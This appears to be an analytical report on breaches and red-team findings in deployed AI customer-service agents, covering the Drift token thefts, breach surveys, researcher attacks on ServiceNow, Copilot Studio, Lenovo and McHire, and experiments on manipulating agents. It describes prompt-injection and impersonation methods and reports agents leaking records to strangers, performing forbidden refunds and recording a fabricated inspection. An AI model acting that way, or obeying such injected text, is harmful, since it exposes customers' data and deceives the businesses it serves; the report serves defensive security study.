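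The attack started outside the chat window. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, Salesloft traced it to its account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. Between March and June 2025, the thieves downloaded code from that account, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and stole Drift customers' OAuth tokens. When Salesloft published these findings in September, it had not explained how the thieves got into GitHub, how they moved from there to Amazon's cloud, or why the tokens were stored there.

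Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response firm, Mandiant, describe what followed in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from the Salesforce systems of Drift's customers. They took records of users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Larsen and colleagues conclude that these credentials were the main aim. The stolen records could therefore give the thieves access to a company's other systems.

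On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. The thefts then stopped, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesloft had assured customers without a Salesforce connection that the campaign did not affect them. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September.

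### How many organisations the tokens exposed

Google's Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that the group knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers". By September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected.

The figure of 700 covers organisations whose tokens the thieves may have used. Only 22 organisations found evidence of an impact and confirmed it, and that number is a minimum because a company can suffer a theft without announcing it. The 700 is not a firm maximum, since Larsen gave that figure two days before Google extended its warning to Drift's other connections.

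One break-in could reach so many customers because of how the tokens were stored. Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the thieves access to the tokens of any organisation connected to Drift. The thieves then used a program to automate the theft from each organisation. The attack took months to prepare, but each additional victim took little extra work, which fits Schechter and Smith's point about flaws in packaged products.

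### The role of the AI in the Drift thefts

SecurityWeek (2025) reports that Salesloft denied that a weakness in Drift had caused the campaign, and blamed the break-in at GitHub instead. That may be true of the chat software, but the tokens were in Drift's cloud environment. The distinction would hardly be useful to a customer, who had bought the chat window, the servers behind it and Salesloft's protection of the tokens together.

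The thieves bypassed the Salesforce login page, with its password and second factor, by presenting the tokens to Salesforce directly. Testers trying to fool the chat agent would not have discovered this route, and even a model that refused every malicious request would not have stopped the thieves.

The route was not specific to AI either. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) records a similar campaign in November 2025, in which thieves broke into Gainsight, a supplier of customer-management software, and reached another 285 Salesforce systems. A calendar or accounting program with the same permissions would have exposed the same records. AI contributes less directly, because an assistant is more useful with access to more data, so companies have a reason to give it tokens for many systems. Nudge Security, a vendor that sells protection against this risk, describes a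 later breach at the web company Vercel, in which an attacker used a token that a single employee had granted to the AI company Context.ai.

The Drift thefts are a clear case of a chat channel adding a route for attackers. The companies kept their Salesforce login pages but added a route that bypassed them. We don't know whether it was the easiest way into any particular company, since some may have had weaker defenses elsewhere, but it was easy enough for the thieves to choose it. A company could have made the route less valuable by giving Drift access only to the records the chat needed, or by keeping passwords out of its support cases.

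### What the breach surveys measure

Two attacks, however well documented, are too few to estimate how likely a company is to suffer a similar one. Three kinds of source are more useful for this, though none was designed for it. IBM (2026) sponsors a yearly survey of organisations that have suffered a breach. Verizon collects breach records from nearly a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and police forces. The AI Incident Database, which lists its Instagram entry as *Incident 1510* (2026), is a public catalogue of harm involving AI and relies mainly on press reports.

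| Source | Sample and period | Closest figure | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 602 breached organisations, March 2025 to February 2026 | More than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications | Organisations that had suffered a breach |
| Verizon | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | 48% involved a third party | Breaches that contributors knew about |
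| AI Incident Database | Reported harm involving AI | One entry for all the Instagram takeovers | No denominator |

IBM surveyed only organisations that had already suffered a breach, so its figure of one in five applies to those organisations, not to all companies. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI assistants, 100 of them suffer a breach in a year and 20 of those breaches involve the assistant. A survey of the 100 would give 20 percent, although only 2 percent of companies with assistants had the problem. The result would still be 20 percent if 500 companies suffered a breach and 100 of those breaches involved the assistant, but then 10 percent of companies with assistants would have had the problem.

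The question also covers more than AI channels. An attack on "AI models or applications" could involve a customer-service bot, a program that reads X-rays or a model that the company is still training. A company that lost records through Drift might see the incident as an attack on an AI application or as a theft from Salesforce.

The share has grown since the previous edition, IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025), in which 13 percent reported such a breach and another 8 percent did not know whether they had suffered one. If all of the uncertain organisations had been victims, the 2025 figure would have been 21 percent. Part of the growth may therefore come from companies getting better at recognising these attacks, and part from the spread of AI.

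Among organisations with an AI-related breach, IBM found that the most common causes were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and wrongly configured cloud systems, each named by 27 percent. The Drift thefts fit the first description well. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from structural weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than flaws in a particular model. The numbers are small, since a fifth of 602 is about 120 organisations and 27 percent of those is about 32. IBM also found that prompt injection led to average losses of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. So attacks on the model itself do happen and can be expensive, but the average loss doesn't show how often they occur.

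IBM reports that 92 percent of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for their AI. Across all organisations in the survey, 60 percent did not use access controls on AI models and data. If 20 percent of all the organisations had an AI-related breach, then about 31 percent of those without controls had one, compared with about 4 percent of those with controls. The difference is large, but the two survey questions may have defined access controls differently, and people who have just suffered a breach are likely to judge their controls harshly. IBM also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells products for securing AI.

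IBM also reports that one malicious breach in four was "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people or write malicious software. This figure doesn't measure attacks through AI channels, since the attacks may have come through any channel, including an ordinary phone line.

### Where an AI channel would appear in Verizon's data

Verizon has a much larger sample but classifies breaches differently. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, deceptive messages in 16 percent, stolen credentials in 13 percent and pretexting in 6 percent. Pretexting means deceiving someone with an invented story during a live exchange, such as a call to a help desk. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) describes AI as an aid to attackers and as a place where employees paste confidential material, but it gives no figure for attacks that came in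 through a company's own chat assistant.

Such attacks may still be in the data under other names. An investigator could record a case like Instagram's as a software flaw, because a check was missing, or as pretexting, because the thief posed as the owner. Drift belongs among breaches that involve a third party, which rose from 30 to 48 percent of the total in a year. According to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents*, Verizon includes suppliers that provide a company's software, store its data or connect to its systems, so the figure covers far more than AI products.

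The result also depends on which step of an attack route the analyst counts. Stolen credentials were the way in for 13 percent of breaches, but they were involved at some stage in 39 percent. A chat assistant that reveals one password at the start of a long attack would be counted in one of these measures but perhaps not in the other.

The definition of a single breach matters even more. Verizon counts breaches of organisations, so the Drift campaign could contribute several hundred if the thieves reached that many companies. The Instagram takeovers would probably count as one breach at Meta, however many users lost their accounts. This edition doesn't include them because its data end in October 2025. IBM's survey ends in February 2026, which is also too early to include them.

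Verizon discloses these limits. Its stated margin of error for breaches is less than one percentage point because it has so many records, but that margin covers only chance variation. The records come from whoever agreed to contribute, and breaches that thieves or victims make public are more likely to enter the sample. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the report, explains that an attack appears in it only if the attack succeeds, somebody notices it, it meets the report's criteria, and a contributor has access to the record. The report therefore leaves out attacks that a control stopped.

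Individual entries can be unreliable too. Verizon's review of the year attributes the Drift thefts to a group called UNC6040 and lists Google among the companies whose Salesforce systems the thieves entered. Larsen and colleagues call the group UNC6395 and say Google was not a Drift customer. Verizon may have merged two campaigns from the same summer against Salesforce customers.

### What incident databases leave out

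The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Instagram takeovers, with two press reports attached. It gives an approximate date of 31 May and describes the incident as takeovers of high-profile accounts. It omits the figure of 20,225 and the start date of 17 April, both of which are in Maine's public register. The entry lists the Obama White House account among the reported targets. The Next Web reports that Meta confirmed the hack of that account but disputed that the thieves had used the support tool.

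The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from news stories. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) attributes the harm to a malfunction in the chatbot's security logic. A researcher who relied on such summaries would record an AI failure, while one who read Meta's letter would record a missing check in ordinary software. A count of AI failures based on these summaries therefore depends partly on how early journalists wrote their stories.

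Reporters are more likely to cover a theft if the victim is famous or if a chatbot, rather than a clerk, gave away the account. Press-based databases therefore probably exaggerate how often AI channels fail compared with human desks. Thefts through AI channels that attract little attention create the opposite bias, because they may never be recorded. If the Instagram thieves had stuck to obscure accounts and kept their method off Telegram, Meta might have taken longer to notice, and neither database would have had an entry. These biases may not cancel out, and nobody knows which is larger.

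A successful defence leaves even less of a public trace. There is no breach notice or news story when an assistant refuses a thief, or when a company's software blocks a reset that the model has agreed to. The figures also omit flaws that researchers report before any known theft, such as one in ServiceNow's assistant. Companies could supply much of the missing data from their own logs: how many people asked for a reset through each channel, how many requests the software refused, and how many completed resets the real owner later disputed. With those numbers, Meta could calculate how often its tool helped a thief, and whether its older recovery pages did so less often.

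## Flaws that researchers found in deployed AI channels

When a researcher breaks into an AI channel, we learn that a route existed, but not whether any thief used it or would have found it. McHire is a website where applicants for jobs at McDonald's chat with a bot called Olivia. In ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe how they gained access to the records of more than 64 million applicants in June 2025. Paradox.ai, the company behind Olivia, said in *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that nobody else had used this route and that the two had viewed the details of five people. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI harm, still lists the case as *Incident 1179*, so a count of its entries combines thefts with flaws that only researchers are known to have used.

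Most people who publish such findings sell security services. The security company Zenity, for example, uses its own attack on a customer-service agent to advertise a product that protects such agents. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls Zenity's report sobering but expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. This commercial interest is a good reason to doubt claims about how severe or widespread a flaw is, but a weaker reason to doubt that the flaw exists, because the company responsible often confirms it by fixing it or paying the finder.

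### ServiceNow and the agent behind the chatbot

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run internal services such as IT support. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed scripts for tasks like resetting a password or filing a ticket, and employees can reach it from other programs, such as Slack. When a message arrives from outside, ServiceNow has to check whether it comes from an approved program and which employee sent it. AppOmni, which sells protection for business software, found that both checks were weak in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents.

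Each approved program authenticated with a secret string of characters, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. The system identified the employee by email address alone. Anyone who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore write to the chatbot as that administrator, without a password or second factor.

Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found the flaw, judged that these weaknesses alone posed a "relatively minimal" risk. At most, an attacker could send a human support worker a message that seemed to come from an administrator. The attacker could not see the reply, because the system sent it to a fixed address.

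The flaw became critical because the chatbot could also start AI agents. Costello found that any active agent would run if the user had the right permissions, although users of the platform generally believed that an agent could run only in channels where someone had deployed it. One of the example agents that ServiceNow supplied to every customer could create records in any database table, including the tables that list users and their roles. Posing as an administrator, Costello had this agent create a new user and make that user an administrator. Costello then got a password for the new account through the ordinary forgotten-password page, and so gained full control of the system as an outsider.

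In an attack graph, the ability to write to the chatbot as anyone led almost nowhere until the agent added a further step. A company that found such a flaw in an older chatbot might reasonably postpone fixing it, then forget to reassess it when connecting an agent. ServiceNow's flaw was probably not harmless for long, because the same AI application introduced both the lax connections and the powerful agent.

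The language model received a plausible request from someone the system had identified as an administrator, so the attack could work even on a model that was hard to fool. The permission check passed because it looked up the administrator's permissions. A check on what a customer may do, like the one in Salesforce's order example, is useless if the system has misidentified the customer.

The agent also asked for confirmation before each change. The attacker could not see the question, but a general go-ahead sent after a short wait was enough. If a support worker had asked which contractor the account was for, the attacker would not have given a sensible answer. Requiring the user to repeat a number from the agent's question would also have stopped this attacker. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor before the system links an outside message to an account, which is stronger because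 it also works against attackers who can read the replies.

Finding the route took skill, and Costello used administrator access to read parts of the software that outsiders cannot see. Once found, the route would have been easy to reuse, because the secret, the agent's identifier and the administrator role's identifier were the same for every customer. An attacker would have needed little more than one email address for each new victim. Schechter and Smith's warning about packaged products applies especially strongly here.

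AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week ServiceNow had repaired most of the systems it hosts. It also changed the secret and removed the agent. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Two days later the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw's exploitation as "none". Red Hot Cyber quotes ServiceNow as saying it knew of no attacks on customers through this flaw. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since an attack could have looked like an administrator using an agent.

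AppOmni calls the flaw "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date" in an article that also advertises AppOmni's product for securing ServiceNow's agents. The flaw's official score is high enough to call it severe, but doesn't show that it is the most severe.

### Different checks on the same account

A similar gap can exist between support channels that customers think of as one service. Inti De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, a platform through which companies pay researchers for reporting flaws. De Ceukelaire tested AI customer-service agents over a few weekends and earned more than $50,000 in such payments. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the results without naming the companies, so outsiders cannot check the individual cases, but the payments suggest that companies accepted many of the reports.

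The companies let customers reach their accounts by email, chat or phone, and each channel had its own way of deciding who was asking:

| Channel | Evidence of identity | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The sender's address | Senders can fake it. In some cases the mail server verified one address in a message and the agent used another. |
| Chat | A code sent to the registered email address, with a limit on guesses | The counter treated a different spelling of the same address as a new customer and allowed three more guesses. |
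| Automated phone line | The caller's number, personal details or an emailed code | Callers can fake the number and guess short details. The count of guesses may start again with each call. |

The limit on guesses shows why the channels need a common check. Suppose the chat allows three guesses at a six-digit code, which gives a thief a 3 in a million chance. The phone line also allows three guesses, but it asks for the last four digits of the customer's Social Security number. There are 10,000 possible answers, so the chance per call is 3 in 10,000, a hundred times as high. If the count resets with each call, a thief who makes 1,000 calls without repeating a guess has a 30 percent chance. If the company counts guesses per account, across all calls and channels, the chance stays at 3 in 10,000. The numbers of guesses and calls are invented, but Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report that a tester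 took over an account by repeatedly guessing those four digits.

They also write that the chat counter trick fails if the company generates a new code for every attempt. This overstates the protection. A new code is as easy to guess as the old one, so 1,000 guesses at six-digit codes have about a 0.1 percent chance of success either way. The new codes do warn the customer, who receives an email for each one.

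A strict chat assistant does not protect such a company as long as thieves can phone instead, and in some of these cases the older channel may be the least strict.

Channels that share an account can be weaker together than the weakest of them is alone, because one may reveal the information needed to get through another. Tenable, another security vendor, reports in *TRA-2026-35* that a chatbot from the company Yuma, used by several online shops, disclosed a customer's purchases and delivery address to anyone who entered the customer's email address or an order number. Tenable listed no known solution. The leak harms the customer's privacy, and the postcode in the delivery address might also help an attacker get through the phone lines that De Ceukelaire describes, which accept a billing postcode as proof of identity. This combination is an inference, because Tenable tested no phone line.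 A shop that judged its chatbot harmless because it could only read orders would overlook this risk.

In some of the Intigriti cases, an outsider can reach assets that a company may not realise are accessible through its support channel. A support mailbox often receives login codes for the company's own accounts on other services, such as social media. An agent that reads everything in the mailbox can read those codes, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how an outsider's email could make such an agent pass one on. The outsider could then reach the company's social media account, which customer service was never supposed to have access to.

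Human approval did not always help, because the reviewer depended on what the channel displayed. In one case, an attacker's email contained an invented earlier exchange. The support software displayed the invented part as a real message from the company's own staff, and the agent treated it as approval for a $4,200 refund. In another technique, the email program shows the employee one version of a message while the agent reads another. Human approval adds little protection if the attacker controls what both the agent and the person see.

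### Agents that obeyed an email

Zenity's attack depended on getting the model to follow the attacker's instructions. In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without writing code. The agent reads emails from clients, looks up their earlier projects and forwards each request to a suitable consultant. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified replica with the same parts: a mailbox open to anyone, a file listing who handles which account, and tools for looking up customer records in Salesforce and sending email.

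The researchers wrote to the mailbox as strangers. Their first emails got the agent to reveal the name of its file and a list of its tools. Later emails got it to send the whole file, then dozens of customer records. No employee had to click on or approve anything.

Each tool worked as its builders intended, but a stranger could use an email to control which records the agent looked up and where it sent them. Tamir Ishay Sharbat, one of the researchers, said in SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) that such agents often have filters on what comes in and what goes out, but "no filter between the LLM and its tools". A rule in ordinary software that limited outgoing messages to the company's own consultants would have blocked these replies while still letting the agent do its job.

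Microsoft rated the flaw critical, issued a fix in April 2025, about two months after the report, and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a filter that recognises malicious instructions, and that other wordings would get past it. Microsoft did not describe the fix. If Zenity is right, the fix made this route harder to exploit but did not close it, and the iterated weakest-link model does not account for partial repairs of this kind.

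The replica shows that an agent of this design could leak its records. Zenity did not attack McKinsey's own agent, which may have had restrictions that the video did not show. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter about the same research, reports finding more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. That count does not show how many had access to anything valuable or would have followed a stranger's instructions.

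An attack on Lenovo's customer service chatbot exploited flaws in both the model and the support system around it. Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, reports that researchers at Cybernews used a single 400-character message to get the chatbot to produce harmful output. The support system did not handle that output safely and exposed the session cookies of human support agents. A session cookie is a small file that keeps someone logged in, so an attacker who copies it can enter the support system without a password. The attack would probably have failed if the model had refused or if the support system had displayed the chatbot's output as plain text.

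### Assistants with more authority than their users

*Confused Deputies in Slack* (Beede) describes a month of authorised attacks on two assistants that a company's employees used in the messaging program Slack. One helped with IT and security, and the other with software development. Both could act in connected services through service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person. These accounts had more permissions than the employees who made the requests, so the assistants were confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler.

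When several people wrote in one thread, the assistant also failed to keep their data separate and revealed information from employees' Gmail and Zoom accounts to their coworkers. A phone clerk who deals with one caller at a time is less likely to make this mistake.

The assistant also kept its access to GitHub after a user had disconnected GitHub. A company that suspects a theft usually responds by cancelling permissions, as Salesloft and Salesforce did with Drift's tokens. If the assistant keeps its access anyway, the company may believe it has closed a route that is still open.

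Beede also got an assistant to reveal part of a service account's credentials and to post a fraudulent message in a channel that all staff could read. Such a message is more convincing from the company's own assistant than from an unknown sender. Beede does not report in the published summary how many attempts the attacks took. Beede works for Life360, which makes a family-safety app, so the finding is less likely than most to be an advertisement for security services.

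### Flaws in the software around the model

The German security consultancy SRLabs reached a large company's employee records without saying anything to its AI assistant. Rehme, Piontek and Marx explain in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent* that the assistant's server still had a debug setting switched on. This setting helps programmers find mistakes by displaying the server's internal details whenever an error occurs, but on a public server anyone can see them. The details included an administrator's username and password.

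With that login, the researchers could read every conversation between employees and the assistant, open uploaded files and change the assistant's instructions. They also found working access tokens for the company's Microsoft identity system. One token let its holder look up any user in a directory of millions of employee accounts, and the researchers made a single test request to confirm that it worked. The company has since fixed the problems.

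Any web application can have a debug setting left on. Rehme and colleagues argue that AI assistants make such mistakes more damaging because the assistants collect credentials for documents, calendars and identity systems. They also say that managers in a hurry to launch an assistant concentrate on the model and neglect the server. SRLabs sells checks for these problems, but the Drift thefts are independent evidence that stored tokens can be worth more to a thief than the chat.

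Carroll and Curry applied for a job through McHire and tried a prompt injection on its chatbot, Olivia. It failed, apparently because the bot could only choose from prepared answers. They then noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's own staff and got in with "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant with no real applicants. But each applicant's conversation had a number, and when they requested a different number, the server returned a stranger's name, address and phone number without checking whether their restaurant was allowed to see them. Mellafe Zuvic's audit found the same kind of missing check in kits for building agents.

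Carroll and Curry needed both flaws to reach the records. A strong password would have kept them out of the test account, but anyone with another restaurant's login could still have read all the records. The missing check was therefore the more serious flaw, although news headlines focused on the password.

Paradox.ai disabled the password within two hours of the report and fixed the server by the next day. It disputes the scale, saying that most of the chat records contained no personal information about applicants. Five of the seven records that the researchers downloaded did contain some, but the researchers chose those records themselves, so the sample doesn't establish the overall proportion.

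Paradox.ai said that the test account had been unused since 2019, that its penetration tests (break-in attempts by hired specialists) had missed the flaw, and that the problem was limited to one client. Krebs on Security (2025) found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer at the end of June 2025, and that the developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large clients. The company replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked. A security adviser quoted by Communications of the ACM said such lapses often happen because the client and the supplier each assume that the other has dealt with default passwords.

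A flaw in a shared platform can also let an attacker reach one chatbot through another. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), the security company Varonis found that someone who had taken over one chatbot on Google's Dialogflow CX could monitor its conversations and impersonate it. In some cases, the attacker could also interfere with other chatbots in the same cloud project. If a company ran a bot that gave opening hours in the same project as one that served bank customers, an attacker could have used the first to interfere with the second. Google has fixed the flaw.

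### What failed in each case

The cases, including the two recorded attacks on Instagram and Drift, fall into four overlapping groups: someone persuaded the model, the system did not establish identity, permissions were too broad, or ordinary software around the model was flawed. The last column is for a hypothetical model that resists every prompt injection.

| Case | What failed | Would such a model have stopped the attack? |
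|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Identity; permissions | No |
| Support agents tested by De Ceukelaire | Mostly identity; sometimes the model | In some cases |
| Yuma's shop chatbot | Identity | No |
| Instagram | Identity, through a bug in ordinary software by Meta's account | No |
| Slack assistants | Permissions; the model | In part |
| Zenity's replica | The model; permissions | Yes |
| Lenovo | The model; ordinary software | Yes |
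| SRLabs' client | Ordinary software; permissions | No |
| McHire | Ordinary software | No |
| Dialogflow CX | Ordinary software | Probably not |
| Salesloft Drift | Ordinary software and stored tokens | No |

Some of these labels are open to dispute. MITRE lists the ServiceNow flaw under unnecessary privileges, while AppOmni starts its account with the failure to establish identity. Both are accurate, because fixing either problem would have prevented the takeover Costello demonstrated. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) argues that a more capable model would have given away the same Instagram accounts.

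The table shows that a company could buy the most resistant model available and still be exposed in most of these ways. It doesn't show that models are hard to persuade, because researchers, like attackers, tend to take the easiest route and may stop once they are in. SRLabs, for example, had no reason to test the model after finding an administrator's password on an error page. If companies fix default passwords and debug settings, persuading the model may become the easiest route left.

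### How common the flaws are

Published break-ins don't show how common a flaw is among chatbots, because researchers rarely publish tests that found nothing. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring this in *When AI Meets the Web*. They examined 17 plug-ins that let small businesses add a chatbot to a website, and found them on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024.

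Eight of the plug-ins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, stored the conversation history in the visitor's browser and accepted it back without checking for changes. A visitor could therefore rewrite the history and add messages that appeared to come from the site's operator. Developers train models to give the operator's messages the most weight, so a forged one undermines that training. In the team's experiments, forged histories made attacks three to eight times as effective at producing behaviour the operator did not want.

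Fifteen plug-ins had a different weakness. They could collect text from the website for the chatbot to use but did not separate the owner's text from customers' reviews and comments. About 13 percent of a random sample of shopping sites had already exposed their chatbots to text that outsiders could write.

The figure of 8,000 sites probably overstates the number of working chatbots, because only 125 of the 200 sites the team visited had one that answered. At that rate, about 5,000 would work, although the share may differ between plug-ins. The study also left out the more expensive products that larger companies use, which Kaya and colleagues consider less prone to these problems. The maker of the most popular plug-in fixed the flaws after the team reported them, but many others remained vulnerable.

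A flawed chatbot does not necessarily give an attacker access to sensitive data or other systems. Researchers at Pen Test Partners found that Eurostar's chatbot also failed to protect its conversation history properly, and they got past its safety rules. But SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data, and CX Today's *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the prompt injection exposed no other users' data. Akdag, in *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, similarly got a company's support chatbot to reveal its full instructions and descriptions of its tools, which could help an attacker plan but are not customer records. Many of the chatbots that Kaya and colleagues studied may be equally poor targets if they only answer questions about products. However, more plug-ins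 now offer tools such as order lookup, and each new tool can let an attacker use a previously harmless flaw to reach sensitive data or other systems. Pen Test Partners warned Eurostar of the same risk if it lets its chatbot handle bookings or accounts.

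## Experiments on how often AI agents can be manipulated

A published break-in shows that someone persuaded a model once, but an attack graph requires an estimate of how often that step works. Experiments measure this by giving an AI agent rules and tools, attacking it many times and counting how often the attacks succeed. Some studies define the attack success rate as the share of attempts that succeed, and others as the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds, so the same model can look strong or weak depending on the measure.

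### Customers who lie to a service agent

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had to follow the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The attacker was a group of language models that read the policy, planned a deception and then chatted with the agent as a customer. For example, a customer whose ticket did not allow cancellation might claim to have bought insurance. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the specific forbidden action. The team ran each of the 20 airline scenarios four times.

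With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, 70 percent of the airline conversations ended in the forbidden action. With four other models as the agent, the rate ranged from 54 to 80 percent. But a simulated customer who asked GPT-4o for the same things without a plan got them in 42.5 percent of conversations. Much of the weakness therefore came from the agent following its rules poorly, which an attacker could exploit without skill.

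The shop's agents had a simpler rule: they had to authenticate customers before doing anything sensitive. GPT-4o broke this rule in 2.5 percent of 120 conversations, and Qwen2.5, the weakest model, broke it in 31.7 percent. Following a rule about one fixed step may be easier for a model than working out which tickets qualify for a refund.

All of these models are old. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents for a simulated retailer with 33 tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, played the dishonest customers. It could not see the retailer's policy, so it had to learn the rules by talking to the agent, and it changed its approach after each refusal. The researchers wrote 17 attack scenarios and made nine versions of each by changing names and records, which gave 153 conversations per model.

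Their headline figure counts a conversation as a failure if the agent did something forbidden, but also if it resisted the attack and then failed to complete a related request that the policy allowed. Only the first kind of failure helps a thief:

| Agent | Headline failure rate | Called a forbidden tool | Failed only to complete the permitted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 48.4% | 22.9% | 23.5% |
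| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 20.9% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.5% | 21.6% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.0% | 12.4% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 12.8% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% | 6.0% | 22.2% |

The remaining failures were rare and involved other unauthorised changes. In one successful attack, the agent explained that a technician had to inspect a damaged sofa before the shop would replace it without collecting the old one. The customer then spoke as if the inspection had taken place. The agent shipped a new sofa and recorded a technician's finding, although no technician had visited. In another conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 refused a customer who tried eight different arguments over 15 messages, and then completed a refund that the policy allowed.

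The differences between the models are less certain than they appear in the table, because nine versions of one scenario are almost the same test. Claude Opus 4.8 called a forbidden tool in nine conversations, and all nine could come from a single weak scenario. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues accounted for the similarity between versions, the margin of error on a single model's headline rate was about ±18 percentage points.

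When they also had the customer make an unrelated, legitimate request before the attack, the average headline rate rose from 39.3 to 56.3 percent. Longer conversations alone did not have this effect, and resending the full policy to two of the models before the attack did not reduce it. The researchers conclude that the first request builds trust. Whatever the cause, a thief can easily add a harmless request, and a filter that examines each message separately would have no grounds to block it.

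Agents are especially easy to manipulate when the forbidden action looks like ordinary work. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested customer-service agents on six kinds of harm. When attackers made openly malicious requests without tricks, the agents committed financial fraud but none of the other five harms, which included disclosing personal data. An agent uses the same tool for an honest refund and a fraudulent one, so it has to check the details of the policy to tell them apart. When the researchers optimised their attacks, financial fraud succeeded 95 percent of the time against both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

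Simulated customers may also be worse at deception than people. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared scams designed by people and by language models, using the small model Qwen3-8B as the target. The human designs succeeded 84.3 percent of the time and the best AI designs 31.3 percent. In the AI designs, the scammer often asked for a large sum immediately or mentioned details that did not match the victim's profile. In the retail tests, people had written the scenarios and tactics. When the same simulated customer had only a goal and some facts, the headline failure rate fell from 39.3 percent to 20.5 percent.

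### Plain requests for confidential records

An agent may also give away data because nobody told it to keep the data confidential. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models access to a fictitious company's customer records. They then made 240 requests, without deception, for information an outsider should not receive, such as another customer's phone number or the company's unpublished prices. Another language model judged whether the agent refused or showed that it knew the information was confidential.

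With the standard instructions, no model passed on more than 2.1 percent of the requests, and four of the nine never did. The agents did not necessarily disclose the data the rest of the time, because an agent that searched for a record and failed to find it would also count as unaware. They also weren't breaking a rule, since the standard instructions did not tell them to refuse.

When Huang and colleagues added such an instruction, the pass rate rose to between 1.7 and 62.9 percent. The best result fell to 47.9 percent in exchanges of several turns. Some models also became less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from completing 38.8 percent of its legitimate customer-facing tasks to 33.1 percent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow the instruction better. But if an agent can access every record, the company still has to anticipate everything the agent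 should withhold.

### Public contests

Contests bring in far more attackers than a research team can employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, without knowing which model they were attacking. An attack succeeded if it made the agent violate its policy, for example by opening another patient's medical records. AI judges first decided whether an attack had succeeded, and human experts handled appeals.

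The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded. The paper reports an average of 12.7 percent because it measures success per user session, which can include several attempts. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions, compared with 27.1 percent for instructions hidden in material that the agent read. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 percent. A shop that tests its assistant only by chatting with it could therefore miss the more successful attacks, such as instructions hidden in a product review or a delivery note.

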